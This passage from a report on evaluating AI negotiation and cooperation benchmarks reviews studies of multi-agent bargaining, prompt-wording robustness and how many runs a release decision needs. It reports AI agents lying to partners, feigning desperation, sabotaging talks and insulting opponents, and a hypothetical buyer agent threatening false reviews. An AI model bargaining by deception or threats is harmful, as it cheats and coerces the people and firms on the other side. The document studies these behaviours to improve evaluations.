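Any price between 40 and 60 tokens leaves both sides better off, so they have 20 tokens of gains to divide. At a price of 45, the buyer gains 15 and the seller gains 5. If the talks fail, each side gets its fallback, which negotiators call a BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). Here the fallback is no trade and no gain, but in real life it might be another supplier's quote.

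The harness knows both private numbers, so it can calculate exactly how well each side did. What it reports is up to the evaluators. Suppose two agents each play the buyer 100 times:

| | Deals closed | Average price | Gain per deal | Total gain | Share of the available 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager agent | 100 | 58 | 2 | 200 | 10% |
| Patient agent | 80 | 48 | 12 | 960 | 48% |

The eager agent closes every deal but earns its user about a fifth of what the patient agent does. The last column is the deal rate multiplied by the share of the gains the agent keeps when it closes a deal, which is 1.00 × 0.10 = 0.10 for the eager agent and 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48 for the patient one.

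Some negotiations should end without a deal. If an object cost 60 to make and the buyer's limit is 40, every price leaves at least one side worse off, so a sensible agent walks away. An agent that closes a deal anyway raises its deal rate even though it has harmed at least one side.

### Six parties and a sports complex

In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) built a much more elaborate game from a classroom exercise. A company that wants to build a sports complex must negotiate with five other parties, including a funder and an environmental group. They must settle five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals.

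Each party has a secret system for scoring deals out of 100 points and a secret minimum score. A deal passes if at least five of the six parties, including the company and the funder, reach their minimum. The agents take 24 turns in total, each seeing only the last six messages. The company's agent then proposes the final deal. If it doesn't pass, each party gets its fallback score, which is usually the same as its minimum.

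With the best prompt, groups of GPT-4 agents reached a passing deal in 81% of about 20 runs, compared with 20% for GPT-3.5. When Abdelnabi and colleagues made the game harder by raising the minimums, which cut the number of passing deals from 55 to 17, GPT-4's success rate fell to 30%.

In one side experiment, each GPT-4 agent had to guess which options the other parties preferred before any talks began. The agents got 61% right from the public description of the game alone, which suggests a possible problem.

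### An agent that talks to nobody

In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) tested whether the agents needed to talk at all. They gave the company's agent its own scores and the public description, and asked it to propose a final deal without hearing from the others. It answered immediately in one version and revised its proposal over six rounds in another. They ran each setup ten times with GPT-4o Mini, a small model from 2024.

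| Setup | Runs with a deal that at least five parties accepted |
|---|---|
| Six agents negotiating | 80% |
| One agent, six rounds of thinking | 80% |
| One agent, one answer | 90% |

Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, succeeded in 60% of runs with six agents. Working alone, it succeeded in both versions, but it gave the same answer every time, so each version counts as one result.

An agent can do this because the description reveals so much about what each party wants. A party called the Environmental League will obviously want the project to improve the environment and will reject permanent damage. Other cities are asking for compensation, so the company can guess that $300 million might satisfy them and that offering nothing would not. The agent still has to reason about which deal to propose, since one picked at random would pass only about 11% of the time. But it is inferring a compromise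 from the description, which is a different skill from negotiating with the other parties.

The other agents matter even less because they never vote on the final deal. The harness counts an agent as accepting whenever the deal meets its minimum, so no agent can hold out for more, refuse out of spite or be bullied into a bad deal. Five of the six agents can affect the result only by persuading the company's agent before it makes its last proposal.

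GPT-4o Mini may not respond much to what other agents say. García and colleagues found that adding an agent instructed to sabotage the talks made no clear difference. GPT-4o Mini's groups succeeded in 70% of runs without a saboteur, 70% with one that had a fixed target, and 90% with one that chose its own victim. In the original experiments with GPT-4, saboteurs cut success from 81% to about 60%.

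#### Little room for a better deal

A deal is Pareto-efficient if no other deal would make one party better off without making another worse off. García and colleagues counted how many of the passing deals were Pareto-efficient.

| Game | Passing deals | Of these, Pareto-efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Base game | 77 | 62 |
| Game 1 | 57 | 47 |
| Game 2 | 66 | 50 |
| Game 3 | 89 | 34 |

In the base game, once the agents have found a passing deal, further changes usually just move points from one party to another without improving the result for the group as a whole. So the group only has to find one of 77 acceptable combinations, and a group that finds a mediocre one gets the same pass as a group that bargains well.

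García and colleagues say that "almost all" passing deals were efficient. This slightly overstates the result for the base game and is wrong for Game 3, where most passing deals were inefficient. Game 3 would therefore be a better starting point for repairing the benchmark, which would also require letting the agents vote and making the public description less revealing.

#### Problems with repeating the experiment

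The replication also found mistakes in the code. Because of one, the original count of passing deals in the base game was 55 instead of 77. Another part of the code treated a deal that exactly met a party's minimum as a failure, while the rest treated it as a success. The original experiments used a random speaking order without saving the random seeds, so nobody can repeat those exact runs.

Two models appeared in both studies. Llama 3 70B succeeded in 60% of the original runs and 40% of the new ones, a gap that could easily be chance. Llama 2 13B originally succeeded 57% of the time, but in the replication it failed to finish 80% of its games because it kept producing irrelevant text. The replication changed some software settings, so these failures may not be due to the model itself.

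Formatting also affected the results. The smallest Qwen model often put the wrong markers around its answer, and the harness couldn't find a deal in 60% of that model's games. Other small models left out the markers that separate private notes from public messages, so the harness sent their secret plans to everyone.

### What ten runs can show

García and colleagues conclude that the benchmark fails to measure communication and negotiation, because the silent agent did just as well. Their evidence doesn't quite prove this. If two setups each succeed in eight runs out of ten, a 95% confidence interval for the difference between them extends from 34 percentage points in favour of talking to 34 points against it, so talking could still help a great deal or do real harm. Showing that the two success rates are within 10 points of each other would take roughly 270 runs of each setup.

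Some of the study's results suggest that conversation helps. With a different prompt, GPT-4o Mini succeeded in 70% of runs when the agents talked and 30% when one agent worked alone. That gap could be chance too, since two equally good setups would produce a gap at least that large nearly a fifth of the time. When one agent had instructions to be greedy, Qwen's groups reached a deal in 30% of runs when they talked and in none when they didn't. Conversation may well matter when an agent behaves in ways the description doesn't predict.

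The objection to the benchmark holds even if the two setups aren't equal. An agent that spoke to nobody succeeded in nine of ten runs, so its true success rate is very likely above 55%. If a company set the pass mark at 50%, this agent would pass a negotiation test without negotiating. A no-communication baseline takes little work to run, and every arena should publish one alongside its other control conditions.

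### Three designs that came after

#### NegotiationArena: two agents and a price

NegotiationArena avoids some of these faults by being simpler. Both agents decide for themselves whether to accept an offer, and neither can see the other's limit. The agents play the seller-and-buyer game, swap two kinds of resource, or decide how to split $100. Bianchi and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, running 60 negotiations for each pair in each order.

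Turn order strongly affected who won the resource-swapping game. GPT-4 won 76% of the time when it moved second against Claude 2.1, and Claude 2.1 won 72% of the time when it moved second against GPT-4. Testing only one order would have made whichever model moved second look clearly better. A win meant only getting more than the other side. As the second player, GPT-4 won more often than Claude 2.1 but earned less on average.

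These models are long out of date, but evaluations still need to test both roles and report the payoff as well as the win rate.

#### PieArena: cross-play and a human baseline

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses scenarios from business-school courses, such as a job offer or a property sale. Zhu and colleagues narrowed 326 models to 13, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. To qualify, a model had to walk away reliably when no good deal was possible. In cross-play, each model met every other model six times in each role in each scenario.

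Instead of counting wins, PieArena's ranking uses the share of the gains that each side takes. It gives each model a skill rating, and adjusts for who speaks first and which role is easier:

expected share = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = own skill − partner's skill + first-speaker effect + role effect

With a skill advantage of 0.4 and no other advantages, a model should take about 60% of the gains. This is a much fairer comparison than a raw win rate, but it still ranks models by bargaining strength, because one side can only get a larger share if the other gets a smaller one.

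Self-play in the job-offer scenario measures something closer to cooperation. The two sides care about different issues, so they can both gain by trading concessions. For example, a recruiter might offer an early start date in exchange for a lower salary. The score is the total value the pair creates, as a share of the maximum. Twenty-three pairs of business-school students averaged 87%, two copies of GPT-5 averaged 96%, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 80%. Opus 4.5's average rose to 90% when Zhu and colleagues added software that helped it track its partner's preferences and plan ahead.

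The students also negotiated directly with GPT-5. In a property sale, GPT-5 took 60% of the gains on average. In a hiring negotiation it took 46%, which was not significantly different from an even split, although the students had just been coached in that kind of negotiation. The human baseline makes the scores much easier to interpret, because evaluators can compare models with people as well as with each other. But the baseline comes from one business school, and students bargaining for course credit may behave differently from suppliers with money at stake.

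#### TERMS-Bench: a partner with known rules

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs every model in TERMS-Bench with the same partner, a program instead of another language model. The program has a hidden price limit, a level of urgency and a negotiating stance, and follows fixed rules for making and accepting offers. GPT-5.2 words the program's decisions but can't change them. Because the evaluators know the rules, they can calculate what an ideal negotiator would have earned.

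Zhang and colleagues ran 13 models, mostly frontier systems from spring 2026, through the same 1,800 episodes. The table gives some results for episodes where a good deal was possible.

| Agent | Deal rate | Share of available gains |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% |
| Simple rule with no language model | 99.9% | 39% |
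| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% |

Doubao's results resemble the eager agent in the earlier example, with the highest deal rate of any model but one of the lowest shares of the gains. The simple rule, which gives up 30% of its remaining room at each offer, matched Doubao's deal rate. For current models, the deal rate is close to useless as a measure of skill.

The episodes with no good deal were no harder for the models. Each of the 13 models played 600 of these episodes. Twelve never agreed to a bad deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so once.

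TERMS-Bench also checks an agent's conduct, but it records only offers outside the allowed price range, deals that break the agent's own limit, and invalid actions. An agent could lie in every message without being flagged, as long as its offers were valid. The program's published rules for accepting and countering offers depend on prices, timing and its own hidden traits, not on what the agent says. A threat would apparently gain the agent nothing, so the test can't show whether the agent would make threats if they worked.

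### Value, deals and conduct

Suppose a third buyer joins the two from the first example. It threatens each seller with false reviews unless the price comes down, and closes 95 of 100 deals at an average price of 42. It gains 18 tokens per deal and 1,710 in total, far more than the patient agent. This buyer would rank first of the three on any scoreboard that records only deals and gains.

A developer has to decide what the negotiation score should measure. The user wants a good price, a marketplace may care more about closing sales, and a release gate exists to prevent harm. These aims overlap, but a model can do well on one and badly on another.

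Bianchi and colleagues told GPT-4 to insult and humiliate its opponent while negotiating how to split $100. It won 82% of the games that produced a winner, but its average payoff was about the same as without the instruction because the talks sometimes collapsed and left both sides with nothing. The win rate excluded those collapses, so it made hostility look more effective than it was. Deception raised GPT-4's payoff more reliably. It earned about 20% more against a standard copy of itself when it pretended to be desperate.

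Tough bargaining doesn't have to be coercive. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between five frontier models. The model with the highest share of the gains and the highest deal rate opened with an extreme price and then made measured concessions. A more accommodating model did worst on both measures as a buyer. Users may want an agent that takes the tougher approach. But a gate that rewarded gains and deals would push developers towards hard bargaining, and evaluators couldn't tell from either measure when that turned into threats.

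#### Deception

PieArena measures deception separately. A language model reads the transcripts, without being told which model wrote them, and judges whether the agent lied. Zhu and colleagues checked its verdicts against those of other AI judges and human readers. The lie rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Grok 4.

Models that lied more than their partners tended to take a larger share of the gains. The association was small, at about 2 percentage points for a typical difference in lie rates, and it can't prove that lying caused the larger share. Still, a gate that rewarded value alone would, if anything, favour models that lie more.

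These figures varied widely with the scenario. One version of OpenAI's o4-mini had a lie rate of 6% in negotiations over several issues and 47% in negotiations over price alone. A model's lie rate is therefore not very meaningful unless it is reported with the type of negotiation. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) also found that o4-mini was the model most prone to inventing claims about its fallback.

The company also has to decide which lies matter. A buyer whose limit is 60 might say "I can't go above 45", a bluff that many human negotiators would consider fair. Inventing a rival quote or lying about the condition of the goods is much more serious. A judge that treats all lies equally could fail a model for ordinary haggling.

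Sometimes agents behave differently but reach the same outcome. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran auctions in which bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. With both models they tested, the item went to the right bidder in all 30 auctions. But one model always bid its true value, while the other did so only once and usually bid close to it. Bidding close to the true value is hardly a lie, but an evaluator who looked only at who got the item would have missed the difference between the models.

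#### Spite and threats

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested language models on the standard ultimatum game, in which rejecting an unfair offer leaves both players with nothing. After the researchers induced sadness or disgust, most models rejected more offers, as people do. The paper suggests that the models may have learned this pattern from descriptions of the human experiments.

Even in people, refusing a low offer doesn't by itself prove spite. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) discusses earlier experiments that found two kinds of people who reject low offers. Some gave generously when they could divide money however they liked and the other person couldn't refuse, so they seem to reject low offers in defense of fairness. Others gave nothing in that task, which looks spiteful. Evaluators could give a model both tasks and treat a refusal as a warning sign only if the model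 is also stingy when the other player can't refuse.

Threats are the largest gap in what these benchmarks measure. PieArena's six behavioural measures cover lying, reputation, arithmetic, valid output, the deal rate and whether the agent respects its own fallback, but not threats. TERMS-Bench's main measures don't cover threats either. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes another recent suite, AgoraBench, which looks beyond profit and scores agents on how well they match human bargaining preferences. That score could still reward threats, because people may prefer an agent that gets them a lower price by frightening the seller.

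The experiments with hostile agents don't fill the gap either. Abdelnabi and colleagues told one agent to isolate another party, and the victim ended up with a worse deal. That is evidence of what GPT-4 could do when told to, but a gate for unauthorised threats requires evidence of what a model does when told only to get a good price.

Evaluators could add partners that give in to threats, to test whether an agent makes threats when it can gain from them. They should report threats, lies, gains and deals as four separate numbers. A good record on threats should count only if the agent bargains competently, because an agent that accepts every opening offer will never threaten anyone.

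### Verdict

The table judges the three best-documented designs against the six requirements. NegotiationArena's results are too old to support a decision about a current model.

| Requirement | Six-party benchmark | PieArena | TERMS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm named | Not met. The score records agreement and identifies no victim. | Partly met. The lie rate points to a harm to partners, but the company must decide which lies count. | Partly met. The score reveals how much a user loses to poor bargaining, but no harm to partners. |
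| Construct shown | Not met. An agent that talks to nobody can pass. | Partly met. Separate measures distinguish bargaining from arithmetic and formatting, though a high share of the gains isn't cooperation. | Met for price bargaining against its own program. Not met for cooperation. |
| Wording varied | Not met. New names for the parties made little difference, but GPT-4's success ranged from 15% to 81% depending on which reasoning steps the prompt asked for. | Not shown. | Not shown. The ranking held up well with real product prices, but the researchers didn't isolate the effect of wording. |
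| Verdict repeatable | Not met. Ten or 20 runs leave too much to chance. | Partly met. The ranking comes with margins of error, but depends on which models take part. | Partly met. The partner is fixed and the margins are narrow, but each model played each episode only once. |
| Result reproduced | Partly met. A second team found similar patterns after repairing the code, but some scores differed widely. | Not shown. The code and data are public. | Not shown. |
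| Conduct predicted | Not shown. | Not shown. The sessions with students are a first step. | Not shown. |

All three are research measures for now. TERMS-Bench is the closest to being ready for a system card, and would be ready if its scores stayed stable when the wording changed. The company should then label the result "price bargaining", because readers who saw it under "cooperation" would take a high score to mean that the model treats its partners well.

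## Test whether the score survives rewording

Nobody has yet shown that scores from Melting Pot, GovSim or the negotiation arenas stay the same when evaluators reword the prompt. Customers will write their own prompts, and if a model passes with the evaluators' wording but would fail with a customer's, the company has learned very little about how the model will behave for that customer.

### Changes that should and shouldn't matter

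Evaluators can change how a game is presented without changing the game itself. They can turn a paragraph into a bullet list, reorder the options, use synonyms, or call the two moves "blue" and "yellow". *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) defines two versions as equivalent if every move in one matches a move in the other, and every combination of moves gives each player the same payoff in both. If "blue" means cooperate, two players who choose blue must still get the points for mutual cooperation. The definition covers only moves and payoffs, so evaluators should also check that the agent has the same goal, number of rounds and information about its partner.

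Other changes, such as new payoffs, a longer or shorter series of rounds, or different partners, produce a different game, and a sensible agent should respond to them. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when the partners were shuffled. Most of the language models did not react this way. Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions, so it would get a perfect mark for stability despite ignoring a change that matters. A test of rewording therefore needs at least one change that should affect the score.

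Multiplying every payoff by the same number is a useful check because game theory predicts that it will have no effect. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that it substantially changed the cooperation rates of five commercial models, and that the effect depended strongly on the language of the prompt. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that cooperation rates hardly depended on the particular payoffs, but in a different kind of experiment, where agents learned how similar they were to their partners. A company can't assume that either result applies to its own test. It should use abstract points for this check, since an agent could reasonably care more about $500 than about $5.

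A model that sees the words "prisoner's dilemma" may repeat a textbook answer it has memorised. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) found that a model without special training on games retrieved memorised links between names and moves. After training on freshly generated games, models gave nearly the same answers when the moves were reordered or the payoffs rescaled. But recognising labels can't explain everything, because models still cooperated more than people in the experiment with shuffled partners, which used blue and yellow labels.

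### Cover stories are harder to classify

Researchers disagree about whether a game's cover story should affect the score, but it does affect people. In a 2004 experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross, how often people cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma depended on whether it was called the Community Game or the Wall Street Game.

The story in a prompt can also tell an agent how likely its partner is to cooperate. In one version of the stag hunt, cooperating earns 10 points if the partner cooperates and 2 if it defects, while defecting earns 5 and 3 in the same cases. If *q* is the probability that the partner cooperates, cooperating earns an average of 2 + 8*q* points and defecting earns 3 + 2*q*, so cooperating is better whenever *q* is above one sixth. An agent that expects more cooperation from friends than from business rivals therefore has a good reason to treat stories about them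 differently.

However, this explanation doesn't fit the best-known early result. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 on four games with five cover stories, running each combination 300 times. The table gives GPT-4's cooperation rates for two of the stories, as Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues later read them off the published charts. In the prisoner's delight, cooperating yields a higher payoff whatever the partner does.

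| Game | Business meeting | Conversation between friends |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 99% |
| Chicken | 0% | 99% |
| Stag hunt | 82% | 100% |
| Prisoner's delight | 100% | 100% |

With the payoffs that Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues list for chicken, cooperating is worth 3 + 2*q* and defecting 2 + 8*q*, where *q* is the probability that the other player cooperates. A selfish agent should cooperate only if *q* is below one sixth, so expecting a friend to cooperate is a reason to defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent should defect whatever it expects. Yet among friends, GPT-4 cooperated almost every time in all four games, so it was barely responding to the payoffs. The story apparently changed GPT-4's objective. This isn't very surprising, because the friends in the prompt were aiming for a compromise, which is closer to an instruction than to background detail.

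*Same Game, Different Story* adds no new model runs to this evidence. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues turned their chart readings into approximate counts, then shrank all the effects by 30% to be cautious. They chose that figure and don't claim that it estimates the error in their readings. Their confidence intervals leave out that error, so the intervals look more precise than they are. A misreading of a few points couldn't create a gap between 0% and 99%, but that gap comes from a 2023 model.

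The paper's robustness score is also too lenient for a release gate. It rightly compares the two wordings that produce the most different behaviour, on a scale from 0 (opposite behaviour) to 1 (identical behaviour). But a model that cooperates 50% of the time with one wording and 70% with another would score 0.97. GPT-3.5 scored 0.97 even though the friendly story raised its cooperation by 17 to 24 percentage points in every game. Evaluators should report the gap in percentage points instead.

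The company can choose which stories to include based on its claim about the harm. If the claim concerns purchasing agents, the test should use several realistic purchasing stories and report each one separately. Stories about friends or household chores would be irrelevant, even though GovSim's trash version produced very different verdicts from its fishery. If a model fails in one of the purchasing stories, the company shouldn't dismiss the failure as a quirk of the prompt, because customers will use the model in that setting.

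### Layout alone moved cooperation by 76 points

Changing a prompt's layout is much less open to dispute than changing its cover story. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues tested the effect of layout on a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent's persona, a short description of its character and goals, described a strategic player that wanted to maximise its long-term payoff and looked for patterns to exploit in its opponent. They wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bullet list and a table, and ran each version 30 times.

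In self-play, GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. An evaluator who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that layout didn't matter.

GPT-5.2 also played against simple bots. Against one that always cooperated, it earned 2 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. Cooperating with this bot earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so GPT-5.2 must have defected in essentially every round with the table and cooperated in every round with the paragraph.

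The three personas aren't worded identically. The paragraph mentions staying competitive at the end of a sentence, while the bullet list and the table each make it a separate item, which may give it more weight. That could explain Gemini's results, since its cooperation fell by 36 points with both the list and the table. It doesn't explain GPT-5.2's results, because the table had almost no effect in self-play.

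The harness may also have introduced errors. If it couldn't parse a reply after one retry, it counted the reply as a defection, so a layout that caused more formatting mistakes would have made a model look less cooperative.

### What the October paper adds

The same four researchers published a longer study in October, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). It used the same game, models and number of runs, so it extends their earlier work and is not an independent replication. GPT-5.2's cooperation was 98.2% with the paragraph and 23.0% with the bullet list. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 62 to 88 points, so the effect is very unlikely to be chance.

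The table gives the changes in self-play, in percentage points. The last two columns give the largest gap between any two versions. The game descriptions used standard, moral or risk-related language, and the memory formats presented past rounds as a table or a story, with or without summary statistics.

| Model | Bullet list instead of paragraph | Table instead of paragraph | Game description | Memory format |
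|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75 | −1 | 19 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −78 | −14 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −36 | −36 | 9 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1 | −8 | 9 | 1 |

Partners can magnify or hide the effect of a layout. Replacing GPT-5.2's paragraph with a bullet list changed its cooperation by an average of 27 points against four bots, but by 75 points in self-play. Replacing the paragraph with a table changed cooperation by 59 points against the bots, but by 1 point in self-play. A company that compared the paragraph and the table only in self-play would wrongly conclude that they were interchangeable. Evaluators therefore have to test rewording with the same partners that the gate will use.

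The October paper also gives reason to be cautious about small effects. Both papers include a second simulation, in which 100 agents discuss AI regulation on a social network. In May, showing GPT-5.2's agents more posts significantly increased their contact with like-minded agents, while making more agents active in each round had no significant effect. In October, only the second change had a significant effect. The May paper didn't adjust its significance tests for the number of comparisons, so some of its smaller findings may have been luck. The very large effect of layout on cooperation held up much better.

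### Some scores hardly moved

Rewording doesn't always change the score much. With 30 runs per version, changing the memory format moved cooperation by no more than 6 points for GPT-5.2, 3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini's 14-point gap wasn't statistically significant, but 30 runs were too few to tell a real effect of that size from chance, so Gemini may still be sensitive to the format.

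*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* also tested a rewording, telling agents how "different" they were from their partners instead of how "similar", so "70% similar" became "30% different". The GPT and Gemini models behaved much as before. DeepSeek cooperated slightly less, and Gemma stopped cooperating unless the partner was 0% different.

A score can also survive rewording only because of the choice of game or opponent. GPT-4 cooperated in all 300 runs of the prisoner's delight with each story, but even a selfish player should cooperate in that game. Switching between the paragraph and the bullet list changed DeepSeek-V3.2's cooperation by 1 point in self-play, but by an average of 10 points against the bots.

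### An audit with four verdicts

Ye and colleagues propose a checklist called TRAILS, which separates changes to a simulation's design from changes to its presentation. Design includes the model, the agents' goals and who can interact with whom. Presentation includes format, the order of instructions, wording, the record of past events and the order of turns.

An accompanying "Audit Card" has five steps. Researchers state their claim, classify each change, and register the versions, number of runs and acceptable variation before seeing any results. They then report the size and uncertainty of each effect, and give the claim one of four verdicts. The examples here use the claim that a purchasing model keeps its agreements.

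| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | The claim holds across all the tested changes, with enough versions and runs to be confident. | The model keeps its agreements in every layout and type of purchase tested. |
| Scope-limited | The claim holds only in some of the meaningful conditions tested. | It keeps agreements with regular suppliers but not with one-off sellers. |
| Implementation-sensitive | A choice that shouldn't matter substantially changes the conclusion. | It keeps agreements when its instructions are a paragraph but not when they are a bullet list. |
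| Inconclusive | There are too few versions or runs to decide. | The evaluators tried two layouts, five times each. |

In October, Ye and colleagues applied the card to the claim that GPT-5.2's agents cooperate stably, and judged the claim implementation-sensitive. They classified the persona's layout as irrelevant to the claim and the game's description as relevant.

That classification is the weakest part of the scheme because it depends on judgement and can change the verdict. A developer with a disappointing result could call the wording that caused it "relevant" and present an implementation-sensitive score as scope-limited. Somebody outside the model's development team should classify the changes before the test.

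A company also has to interpret the verdict differently from the researchers. Ye and colleagues designed the card for people who use language models to simulate human societies. If changing the prompt's layout reverses a simulation's result, that result is poor evidence about humans. At a release gate, the same reversal is useful evidence about the model, because some customers will write their instructions as bullet lists and may get the uncooperative agent.

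### How to run the check

A company could adapt the audit to a release gate as follows:

1. Decide which changes shouldn't affect the score, which should, and which cover stories the release claim includes.
2. Write the equivalent versions before testing any of them. They should vary the layout, the order of the options, the labels and the wording. Ye and colleagues warn that two versions are weaker evidence than a wider range.
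3. Give each version to two people who didn't write it. Ask them to reconstruct the payoffs, goal, number of rounds and information about the partner. Rewrite any version on which their answers differ from the original game.
4. Run every version with the same partners, settings and number of episodes. Count unreadable replies separately instead of treating them as defections.
5. Run at least one version with a real change, such as a partner that always defects, and check that the model responds.
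6. Report the score for every version, along with the mean, the gap between the highest and lowest scores, and the worst case.

Writing the versions first prevents evaluators from searching for a wording that gives the answer they want. For the same reason, they shouldn't drop a version after seeing its score unless its payoffs are wrong, in which case they should disclose that they dropped it. To check whether a version is confusing, they can ask the model to state the payoffs before it plays, similar to the quiz suggested for GovSim.

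Ye and colleagues acknowledge that testing every possible change would cost too much, and recommend matching the amount of testing to the strength of the claim. Cost is a weak reason to skip rewording tests on a cheap benchmark such as GovSim, where using six wordings would raise the earlier estimate from $450 to $2,700.

### A model that passes on average

Suppose a company requires a purchasing model to keep at least 80% of its agreements with suppliers. Evaluators run 100 episodes with each of six equivalent wordings, and the model makes one agreement per episode.

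| Wording | Agreements kept |
|---|---|
| Paragraph | 97% |
| Table | 95% |
| Options in reverse order | 94% |
| Synonyms | 92% |
| Past deals as a list | 70% |
| Bullet list | 62% |

The mean is 85%, so the model passes if the gate considers nothing else. But it fails with two of the six wordings, and with the bullet list it breaks 38 agreements out of 100. The gap between the best and worst wordings is 35 points. The company could apply any of these rules:

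| Rule | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The mean is at least 80% | Pass | Good results with some wordings can hide bad results with others. |
| The mean, weighted by how often customers use each wording, is at least 80% | Depends on the customers | The company has to know how customers write, and their habits may change. |
| At least five of the six wordings reach 80% | Fail | The sixth could be disastrous. |
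| Every wording reaches 80% | Fail | A good model can fail by chance. |
| The mean is at least 80% and every wording reaches 75% | Fail | A wording can fall slightly below the standard. |

The simple mean weights all six wordings equally. If half the customers used bullet lists and the rest were spread evenly over the other five wordings, the weighted mean would be 76% and the model would fail.

Requiring at least 80% on every wording produces many false alarms, and the problem grows as evaluators test more wordings. A model that really keeps 85% of its agreements, whatever the wording, has about a 7% chance of scoring below 80% in 100 episodes. The chance that it falls below 80% on at least one wording is about 34% with six wordings and about 75% with twenty.

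For most gates, it is better to combine the mean with a lower minimum for each wording. With a minimum of 75%, the consistent model would fail only about 2% of the time, while the model in the example would still clearly fail. The company should set the minimum according to the harm a broken agreement could cause, and might accept no shortfall if somebody could be injured.

The right rule also depends on who writes the prompt. If the company sells a purchasing agent and controls its instructions, it could release the agent with the paragraph version, as long as it repeats the test whenever it changes them. If it sells access to the model and customers write their own prompts, it can't rely on them to avoid bullet lists. It would have to improve the model and then test it with new wordings as well as the original six, since training on the two failed versions might fix only those.

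## Measure how repeatable the verdict is

A language model may keep an agreement in one episode and break it in the next, even when the wording stays the same. Before a company acts on a verdict, it needs to know how likely its own evaluators are to get the same verdict again, and whether another team could get it too.

### What an unbroken run of passes proves

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *f* of episodes, and each episode is independent of the others. Its chance of passing *n* episodes in a row is (1 − *f*)^*n*. A high failure rate makes an unbroken run of passes unlikely, so evaluators who see one can rule out high values of *f*. By convention, they rule out any value that would give the model less than a 5% chance of its clean record. The highest value left solves (1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives the 95% upper limit:

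*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs, all passed | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

In GovSim's fishery, GPT-4o survived all five games in the original study and all three in the replication. Even if the model and setup were identical in both studies, eight runs without a collapse are compatible with a collapse rate of 31%.

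The upper limit isn't an estimate of the true failure rate, which could be zero. But small tests can miss large problems. A model that collapses in one game out of five has a 33% chance of surviving five games in a row.

To keep the upper limit below 5%, evaluators need 59 runs if none fail and 93 if one does. They should fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good makes it more likely that they get a good result by luck.

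The last row of the table applies to claims about rare harms, such as the earlier example of unauthorised threats in one negotiation out of 1,000. At GovSim's estimated $30 per game, 59 runs would cost $1,770 and 299 would cost $8,970, but 2,995 would cost about $90,000. For a harm that rare, the company may do better to find and test situations that make the harm more likely.

### Count episodes instead of turns

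Evaluators can make a small test look large by counting every decision an agent makes. Suppose a model plays 30 ten-round games of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Both players cooperate throughout in 24 games and defect throughout in the other six. The cooperation rate is 80%, and the evaluators have recorded 600 decisions.

If those decisions were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. But once a game has started badly, the remaining rounds and the other player's record add almost no new information. The evaluators effectively have 30 observations, with a margin of about 14 points. Ye and colleagues avoided this mistake in their tests of prompt layout by treating each whole run as one observation.

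*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports 826,990 decisions by 25 models in 38 games. These came from 51,906 trials, or about 16 decisions per trial, so treating them as independent could make the margins of error up to four times too narrow. The nine frontier models also played only one trial for each combination of game and opponent. The dataset is useful for comparing broad patterns, but it can't show whether Claude Opus 4.6 would do the same thing twice in the same situation.

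The trial counts in the paper are also inconsistent. One part of the experiment supposedly produced 54,560 trials and the other about 3,300, yet the total is below 54,560. Some trials may have failed or been dropped, but the paper should have explained the gap.

### New scenarios often buy more than new runs

Episodes can also be related to one another. A model that misreads a particular supplier's contract will probably misread it in most of the 30 runs that use it. Statisticians call a group of related observations a cluster.

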